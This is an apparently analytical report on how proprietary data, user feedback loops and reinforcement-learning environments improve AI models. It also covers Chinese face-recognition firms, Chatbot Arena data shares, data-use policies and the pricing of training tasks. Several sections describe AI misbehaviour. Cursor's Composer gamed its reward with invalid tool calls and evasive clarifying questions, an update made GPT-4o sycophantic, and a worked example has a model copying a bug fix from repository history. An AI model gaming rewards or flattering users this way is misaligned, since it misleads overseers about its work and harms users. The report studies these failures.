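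Removing the security data from the extra training doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This put it behind another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. But K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks before the extra training, which added 57 points with the security data and 48 points without it. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore came from the rest of the training, including general coding practice. Specialist data adds less when a model can learn much of the same skill from ordinary material.

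The experiment probably understates the effect of having no security data at all. Moonshot did not change K3's original pre-training, which presumably included a great deal of public writing about security. We also cannot convert the result into a compute multiplier, because Moonshot has not published how its test score grows with compute.

### Government data and Chinese face recognition

The most careful study of privileged access to data concerns face recognition, an older kind of AI. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether Chinese face-recognition firms developed more commercial software after police contracts gave them access to surveillance video. Such firms need many images of the same faces from different angles, and police cameras collect far more of these than any private company can. Police in Heilongjiang, for example, contracted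 for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

The economists identified 7,837 face-recognition firms and matched them to nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each firm's new products in a government software register and trained a small neural network to sort the products into commercial, government and general uses. They could not see how much data the firms received, so they classed a contract as data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution police cameras per person than the median when the firm won the contract, and as data-scarce otherwise.

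A simple comparison of firms with and without contracts would mislead, because stronger firms win more contracts, and a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms that all had police contracts but differed in how much data came with them. They fitted this equation:

y_it = Σ_T β1_T × T_it × Data_i + Σ_T β2_T × T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

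Here y_it is the number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t. T_it marks the number of half-years before or after the firm's first contract, and Data_i is 1 if that contract was data-rich. The β2 terms measure the change in y_it around any police contract, and the β1 terms measure the extra change around a data-rich one. The α terms control for events that affect all firms in the same half-year, γ controls for permanent differences between firms, and ε is the remaining error.

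Three years after the contract, firms with data-scarce contracts had released an estimated 5.8 more commercial products, and firms with data-rich contracts an estimated 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) is 20.2% of the number firms had released before their contracts. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, so firms did not increase one type of product by neglecting the other.

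The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have grown alike. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had released more software, but the gap was not widening before the contracts. The result held when the economists controlled for firms' earlier productivity and contract size. It also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may matter most, and when they looked only at firms working outside their home province.

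They then looked for the mechanism. Firms with more data also built more software for storing and managing data, which could have helped their commercial products indirectly, but controlling for this barely changed the main estimate. Yang's explanation, in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), is that a firm can use the same algorithm for police and commercial customers at once.

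Bidding patterns suggest that firms knew the data was valuable. More firms bid on data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices, as we would expect if they wanted the data as well as the money.

The study shows that a government can give firms a useful input they could not buy elsewhere. It does not show that this input puts one firm ahead of all others, since more than a thousand face-recognition firms won government contracts and the benefit went to a national industry. However, Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected firms could discourage newcomers. They counted products and did not measure accuracy, so their 20% figure cannot be converted into a compute multiplier. They expect similar effects where governments hold most of the data, as with health records and satellite images, but they did not test this.

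Government demand can also increase the supply of data. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest in China led governments to buy more facial recognition technology, and they argue that these purchases stimulate further innovation.

### Does a large archive guarantee a lead?

A large private archive does not guarantee the best model. xAI owned X and its posts when it released Grok 4, which scored below GPT-5 despite its larger estimated training compute. Grok 4 might have been worse without X's posts, and they may help most with news and slang, which standard benchmarks hardly measure. But whatever multiplier they provided was too small to make up for OpenAI's other advantages.

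Meta owns Facebook and Instagram but pays publishers for their articles, so posts on those platforms evidently don't fully substitute for edited text.

We can learn little from Anthropic's success without a private archive about how a model would perform without news articles and social media posts, because Anthropic had such text without the owners' permission. It owns no social network and had never paid a news publisher before November 2026, though OpenAI had signed more than a dozen such deals. Media executives said that Anthropic considered its use of publishers' content to be fair use, and Reddit sued it in June 2025 for taking posts without a licence.

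No developer has published an ablation of a private archive, whether Reddit's comments, News Corp's newspapers, X's posts or commissioned expert work. To run one, a developer would train two models with the same compute, one with the archive and one with an equal amount of the best public text instead. Developers have little incentive to publish the result, because a large gain would help the seller raise its price at the next renewal.

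## How do user interactions improve a model, and by how much?

Unlike a news archive, user logs appear only once a developer releases a product, and they keep growing for as long as people use it. Search engines have long used clicks to improve their rankings, and a language model can improve through a similar loop. The developer deploys a model, records what people do with its answers, turns those records into scores and uses the scores to update the weights. It then tests and releases the new version and collects a new set of records from its use.

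Some of the records are explicit judgements by users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Others are implicit signals, such as a programmer keeping or deleting a suggested edit, or sending an annoyed follow-up message. Implicit signals are more plentiful because people produce them without being asked, but they are harder to interpret. For example, a programmer may delete a good edit because their plans changed.

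The most detailed public accounts of the user-feedback loop come from Cursor, a code-editor company that SpaceX has since bought. Cursor was reporting on its own products and chose which results to publish.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor used programmers' responses to its suggestions to stop the model from making unwanted ones. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had used a separate small model to decide whether to show each suggestion. Cursor trained the Tab model itself to make that decision.

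In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above that threshold. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

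Cursor then needs to know how to change the weights. A standard result in RL, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the state of the user's code, and a is the model's action, which may be to show nothing. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, R is the reward, J is the average reward, and E means an average over many cases. In effect, each update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised actions less likely, in proportion to the reward.

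The average must be over actions that the current model takes, so fresh data matters. Suppose the old model often suggested importing an unnecessary library, and an update fixed this. Training on the old logs again would penalise a mistake the model no longer makes, and those logs contain no information about what it now suggests instead. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next update, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

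These logs lose value quickly. A rival with last year's Tab logs could use them to train a model to imitate accepted edits or to build a grader, but it would need its own users to run Cursor's procedure.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and reject far fewer. A filter that removed 21% of the old model's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would raise the acceptance rate by 27%, which is nearly the same improvement. Programmers get fewer interruptions, but the figures don't show that the model writes better code.

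### Composer and real-time RL

Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding jobs, reads files, runs commands and edits programs. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated user may not object when a real one would, or may object to different things. Training on real sessions avoids this mismatch.

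In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. After it updates the weights, it runs the new version through tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a better version several times a day.

The rewards are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say that training needs large batches of data to make progress. A product with many users can collect these batches faster. A rival with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic would take a hundred times as long to collect a batch of the same size, and by then the model in use might be out of date. Cursor has not published how the gains vary with the amount of data, so we do not know how large the batches need to be.

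Cursor's users now typically respond within an hour of an edit. As models take on jobs that run for hours in the background, the company expects feedback to become less frequent, but it expects each response to cover a finished piece of work.

Cursor ran A/B tests of the method on Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error.

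We can't convert these results into a compute multiplier because nobody has published how much a tenfold increase in training compute would raise the share of edits that users keep. A gain of 2.28% would correspond to a multiplier of 1.7 if ten times more compute raised that share by 10%, but to a multiplier of 14 if it raised the share by only 2%. Latency is even less suitable, since a model can become faster without becoming more capable.

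The A/B test also compares the model with and without the extra training, so its result combines the effects of the data and the extra compute. To isolate the value of user logs, Cursor would have to use the same compute to train on more simulated tasks and compare the two models. In ordinary RL, the developer uses compute to generate rollouts for training, whereas here Composer generates them while serving customers. If we leave that serving compute out of the total, real-time RL looks more efficient than it is.

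### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Training on user responses also rewards any unintended behaviour that scores well. Cursor found two cases of this reward hacking in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

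In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so the model received no penalty for code it did not write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function.

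Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Users trying to finish their work will complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. But Jackson and colleagues add that the reward has to capture what users want. In the second case it did not, and Cursor discovered the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code.

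Conversation is probably more vulnerable than programming, because code either works or fails, whereas people often judge a conversation by how it feels. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

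OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of a model update partly to user ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to the model's memory of past chats, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

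An example with invented numbers shows how user ratings can make a model more flattering. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.7, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer scores 0.7 and the flattering one 0.8, so training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its signals, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

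Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward: ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in the test too. Cursor's published metrics may have the same weakness, since they resemble the signals it trains on.

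In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. Developers with user logs still need to pay separately for independent tests and expert judgement.

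### Unequal shares of a public source

Developers can also get user feedback from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and companies advertise high rankings. A developer that connects its own model to the site also receives every prompt sent to that model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. By their estimate, 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site.

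Some of the inequality came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Developers could also collect more data by testing several unreleased versions at once. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The site sends each prompt to two models, often from different developers, so the data in a developer's share is not exclusive to it.

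To measure how much Arena data improves a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight model three times, for the same number of steps, on mixtures with different proportions of that data. The rest of each mixture came from Cohere's collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They compared the resulting models with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

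| Arena data in the fine-tuning mixture | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The three runs used the same training budget, so the difference comes from the data alone. The compute multiplier is about 1 or slightly less on MMLU and clearly above 1 on ArenaHard, but we cannot calculate the ArenaHard multiplier without knowing how win rates rise with compute. The paid human comparisons in Davidson and colleagues' survey showed the same split between raters' preferences and standard benchmarks.

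Part of the gain may come from repetition. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025, so a developer that trains on a large sample of one month's prompts also trains on some of the next month's test. The rest may reflect the tastes of Arena users, who are disproportionately software developers and like puzzles. The model still becomes more useful to those users, though not better at the skills that MMLU measures.

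The site's operators objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said open models accounted for 40.9% of the site's activity, and that a figure of 8.8% wrongly left out open-weight models such as Llama. This disagreement is mostly about labels, since Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%. The operators also denied favouring large companies, saying they show the best models more often to improve the site for users and let any developer test as many versions as capacity allows. They had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. They did not include the estimated shares of OpenAI and Google among the errors they alleged.

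Their objection to the ablation is more serious. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts, and the judge was an AI model, GPT-4o. The experiment therefore contains no human votes and can't show that a model would gain 112% on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with human rankings on the site. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which might learn to give answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The experiment is evidence of a large gain on prompts like those of Arena users, but the size of the gain is uncertain when people judge the answers.

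### Whose logs can developers train on?

Arena collects little data compared with a popular product. Tab handles about 200 times as many requests in a day as the total number of contests Singh analyzed. But a developer can train only on the logs that its terms of service allow.

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, Scripps News, 2026). The table summarises the rules for three developers, based on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and, for Google, *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026).

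| Developer | Consumer accounts | How users keep chats out of training | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on ChatGPT and Codex by default | Opt out, or use Temporary Chat | No training by default; organisations can opt in |
| Anthropic | May train on Claude Free, Pro and Max chats and coding sessions if the setting is on | Turn the setting off, or use an incognito chat | Consumer terms do not apply to work, government, education or API use |
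| Google | Trains on adults' personal Gemini chats while "Keep Activity" is on, which is the default | Turn the setting off, or use a Temporary Chat | Work and school accounts may have different terms |

OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says that, by default, the company does not train on data from its products for businesses, universities and healthcare providers, or from its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies build its models into their own software. Paying for a consumer plan does not necessarily keep a user's chats out of training. Anthropic's training rules also cover its paid Pro and Max plans, and Google's help pages don't distinguish between free and paid plans.

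Rating an answer can make a conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. In ChatGPT, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down may release the whole conversation. Google also makes an exception for feedback when a user has turned off the activity setting. Anthropic stores the full conversation for up to five years when a user rates an answer, according to its privacy page *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Anthropic can also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse, whatever the user's setting.

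Developers can change these rules, and a change can greatly increase the supply of data. Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had turned the setting on. It then began training on them unless users turned the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms). Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose. For users who allow training, Anthropic also began keeping data for five years instead of 30 days.

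Business customers, by contrast, are gaining more control over their data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores misuse-detection records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists finance, healthcare, law and manufacturing among the industries that helped develop it. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. These customers may use a model heavily for professional work that public text covers poorly, yet add nothing to its training data.

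A large user base therefore may not produce a large training set. Suppose a developer gets 80% of its traffic from businesses that share nothing, and a quarter of its consumer traffic comes from people who opt out. It can train on 15% of its traffic. A rival with a quarter as much traffic, all of it from consumers, would have more usable data at the same opt-out rate.

Anthropic resembles the first developer. More than 80% of its revenue came from businesses, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, though their share of its traffic may differ. MediaPost also cites an Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Yet Claude models did better on software repair than their general ability predicted in Ho and colleagues' 2025 comparison. That comparison came too early for the change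 in Anthropic's terms to have had much effect, so Anthropic must have built most of that strength from other data or methods.

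## How do training environments change what reinforcement learning compute buys?

Training environments are a likely source of Claude's strength in software. Anthropic has been by far the most aggressive buyer of coding tasks from outside suppliers, and its engineers have also built their own for over a year, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The purchases make sense only if the same amount of RL achieves more with good tasks than with poor ones.

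### One coding task, from bug report to weight update

Suppose a user of an open-source program reports a crash, and a volunteer fixes the bug and adds a test that fails without the fix. An AI developer can use this bug to train a model. The environment is an isolated virtual computer containing a copy of the program from just before the fix, where the model can read and edit files and run commands. The task consists of a prompt (the user's bug report) and a grader (a script that runs the program's tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail).

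Developers can make such tasks in bulk. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a research project that started with 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 programs on GitHub. The researchers kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and all tests passed after it. This check and other filters left 21,336 tasks, about one for every twenty proposed changes. Other researchers plant bugs in working programs and keep the bugs that break a test. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

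Other kinds of work need more elaborate environments, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. A simple website copy costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. For office work with no single right answer, another model often grades the result using a rubric.

During training, the model makes several attempts, or rollouts, at the same task. The most common method in open models is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, explain in detail. It compares each rollout's score with the average of its group:

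A_i = R_i − R̄

R_i is the score of rollout i, R̄ is the group's average score, and A_i is the rollout's advantage. If 4 rollouts out of 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Training then adjusts the weights as Cursor did with its Tab model, but uses the advantage in place of the reward.

### Why difficulty decides how much compute is wasted

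If all 16 rollouts pass, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The group has used as much compute as any other and taught the model nothing. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, a group of k rollouts contains both passes and failures with this probability:

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

The term p^k is the chance that all the rollouts pass, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. The table applies the formula to groups of 64.

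| Pass rate (p) | Chance that a group of 64 teaches something | Average rollouts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | about 1,030 |
| 2% | 73% | 88 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 64 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 64 |
| 99% | 47% | 135 |

A developer whose tasks have a 0.1% pass rate needs nearly 12 times as much compute for each useful group as one whose tasks have a 2% pass rate.

This is why buyers of tasks care about pass rates. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that the model never solves may also be impossible because of a design mistake, unless a person has solved it without help. One interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the hardest become learnable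 as the model improves. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer might move on to harder tasks.

Tasks that are too easy can waste much of the compute. Chen and Patel's team at SemiAnalysis trained GLM-5, an open model, on coding tasks with 16 rollouts each, using 128 chips to generate rollouts and 128 to update the weights. On average, all 16 rollouts succeeded on 55% of the problems, so at most 45% of the 16-rollout groups were useful for training. Perfectly chosen tasks would have produced at least 2.2 times as many useful groups from the same number of rollouts. The chips that update the weights spent 74% of their time waiting, partly because so few rollouts were worth training on.

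Developers can also adjust difficulty automatically. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 environments that generate unlimited puzzles and mathematical problems at adjustable difficulty. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, which gets longer once the model solves 90% of the problems at the current level. With a fixed range of easy problems, the share of useful groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With a very wide fixed range, most problems were too hard. Adaptive difficulty kept the most groups useful and led to better results on kinds of puzzles the model had not seen in training.

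### How little each rollout teaches

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that even a useful group of rollouts yields little information for its compute. In pre-training, the model sees the correct answer after every token it predicts. Ord estimates that each token carries at most 16 bits of information at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model writes a whole rollout and then gets at most one bit, for whether it passed.

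Rollouts of early reasoning models ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so they supplied less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Long software tasks may take a million tokens, which yields less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that RL on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

The rollout supplies a full bit only when the pass rate is 50%. At other pass rates, the information in bits is:

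H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 0.14 bits at a pass rate of 2% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A task that the model solves half the time therefore takes much less compute to learn from than a task at the 2% minimum. At a 50% pass rate, a group of 8 rollouts has a 99% chance of containing both passes and failures, compared with 73% for a group of 64 at 2%, and it uses an eighth of the compute.

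Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit, and learning whether an approach works may be more valuable than learning the exact wording of a web comment. But the gap is so large that he still expects it to limit how broadly RL improves a model, even where RL produces great skill at the tasks the developer chose.

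### How much should a developer pay for a task?

The cost of rollouts gives developers a reason to buy expensive tasks. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) made this case on behalf of Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks. It valued compute at $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output, because a developer could sell the compute at that price instead of training with it.

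They put the average rollout on a leading developer's tasks at about 100,000 tokens, growing fivefold a year, and so assumed 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 rollouts per task, as in DeepSeek's R1 model, one training run costs:

500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task

Developers reuse tasks across experiments and final training runs, and five uses bring the compute cost to $2,400 per task. Erdil and colleagues argue that spending that much on compute for a $100 task makes little sense. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

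With $2,400 of compute per task, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The expensive task is the better purchase if it teaches the model more than about 1.8 times as much. If the compute cost only $100, the totals would be $200 and $2,100, and the expensive task would have to teach the model more than 10.5 times as much. The argument for expensive tasks therefore depends on the compute cost per task, which is very uncertain.

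*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the prices of several newer models. The table repeats Mechanize's calculation with these prices, still assuming 500,000 tokens and 64 rollouts.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Compute for one run | Compute for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (Mechanize's original) | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $960 | $4,800 |
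| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $800 | $4,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, at its launch price | $10 | $320 | $1,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after an 80% price cut | $1.20 | $38 | $192 |

For the largest models, the result is higher than Mechanize's, but customer prices include a profit margin. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a July 2026 article in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, Xu (许) reports a discussion in which SemiAnalysis analysts estimated Anthropic's margin on API sales to be at least 85%. On that estimate, five runs with Opus 5 cost Anthropic at most $600. Mechanize's higher figure is right only if Anthropic could have sold the same compute to customers.

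The assumptions about tokens and rollouts also matter. In the GLM-5 experiment, rollouts could not exceed 64,000 tokens and each group had 16 rollouts, so even at Opus 5's price one run would cost at most $26 per task. Leading developers probably use longer rollouts on their hardest tasks, but not on all of them.

### Did task prices rise as Mechanize predicted?

In January 2026, five months after the forecast, most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. These figures came partly from sellers, and exclusive contracts cost more. By July, developers were willing to pay over $5,000 for a single decent coding task, according to Kan and colleagues, and the best ones cost more than $10,000, according to the SemiAnalysis discussion that Xu reports.

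Labour costs help explain these prices. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize pays its software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects each to make only one good task a week, or about $8,000 in salary per task. The models have become so capable that engineers struggle to write problems that are hard enough. Making a task harder can also make it less realistic, as when a financial analyst who has to invent a difficult spreadsheet problem produces one that nobody would need to solve. Suppliers therefore look for recordings of real office work, which also help them write the grader by showing what a good result looks like.

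Mechanize's price forecast came true for the best coding tasks, roughly on time. Its prediction that developers would turn away from cheap, automatically generated tasks has held up less well. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of about 800,000 software tasks in more than nine programming languages, which the team produced by mining GitHub and planting bugs. At $5,000 each, they would have cost $4 billion. Developers evidently combine many cheap tasks with fewer expensive ones, so the average price per task is probably far below the prices that make headlines.

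### When the grader is wrong

More compute can make a model worse if the grader rewards the wrong thing. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. In the bug-fixing example, the copy of the program may still contain its later history, including the volunteer's fix, which would let the model look up the answer instead of working it out.

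Suppose that 2 rollouts in a group of 64 fix the bug honestly and 6 copy the fix from the program's history. The group's average score is 0.125, so all eight have an advantage of 0.875, and the update strengthens copying three times as often as honest debugging. After many updates, the model may copy the fix in every rollout. The score is then 100%, every advantage is zero, and training does nothing to move the model back toward honest debugging. Doubling the compute only gets the model to this point sooner, and a developer who looks only at the score will think that training succeeded.

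Some grading errors slow learning without sending it in the wrong direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a grader by two error rates, the share of wrong solutions it accepts and the share of correct solutions it rejects. If both are 20%, a correct solution earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction.

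In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on short programming exercises and deliberately added random errors to some of the scores. With error rates of up to 20%, the model's final score was within one percentage point of the score with a perfect grader, and at 30% it was within about two, though the margins of error allow for larger losses. All three work at Handshake AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the finding that imperfect graders are good enough.

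Real graders tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a test suite never checks empty lists, a program that crashes on them passes in every rollout, and extra rollouts can't average the error away. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding problems in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The paper also reports a preregistered experiment on how such errors affect training. Their average effect on new problems was limited, the model's accuracy improved despite them, and the share of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow.

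Short exercises give a model few ways to cheat, but cheating is a more serious problem when the model can act for longer, as Cursor found with Composer's clarifying questions. A developer with well-checked graders can therefore use large amounts of RL compute that would be useless or harmful to a rival with poor graders.

### More environments with the same compute

A controlled experiment can separate the value of better environments from the value of more compute. In the most detailed one so far, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues trained small open models, with 4 to 14 billion weights, on mathematics, coding, web browsing and app use. They started with 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 rollouts for each combination of task and environment used in training, then varied one of these three numbers over a 32-fold range while keeping the other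 two fixed.

They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate on tasks kept out of training, and fitted this curve to each set of runs:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

D is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts, L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes, K is a constant, and α measures how quickly the avoidable loss, the part above L∞, shrinks as D grows. For the 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and coding, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments removed about 25% of the avoidable loss, doubling the tasks removed 16%, and doubling the rollouts per task removed 7%. Runs with more environments or tasks used almost the same compute, while runs with more rollouts used proportionally more. α was largest for environments and smallest for rollouts in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain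 tested.

The kind of variety mattered too. He and colleagues distinguished new "worlds", such as a different program to repair or a different app, from new variants of the tools and tests within one world. They compared two sets of 64 environments using the same compute. Training on 64 variants of a single program led the model to solve 18.0% of tasks in programs it had never seen, compared with 26.1% after training on 8 variants each of 8 programs. New problems within an unchanged environment added very little.

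They also compared three ways of spending about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the compute used to generate the tasks and environments. A plan based on their fitted curves reached a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 47.3% for dividing the data budget equally between environments, tasks and rollouts, and 42.9% for spending almost all of it on extra rollouts. The best plan's compute multiplier was about 1.4 over the equal split and 1.7 over the extra rollouts. At budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the three plans had success rates within about a point of each other, so the multiplier grew with scale, the opposite of what Mizrahi's experiments suggest for web filtering. This growth may not continue, since the largest budget was about a millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in our first example.

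Zeng and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with otherwise identical settings, and tested them on 50 environments not used in training. Scores rose with each increase. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the larger collections helped by adding new kinds of problems rather than a greater number of problems.

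Another experiment used a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 chip-hours of RL on 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 chip-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 chip-hours on the 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points. The compute multiplier for this additional training is above 3, and it could be far higher because the old problems might never have produced the larger gain.

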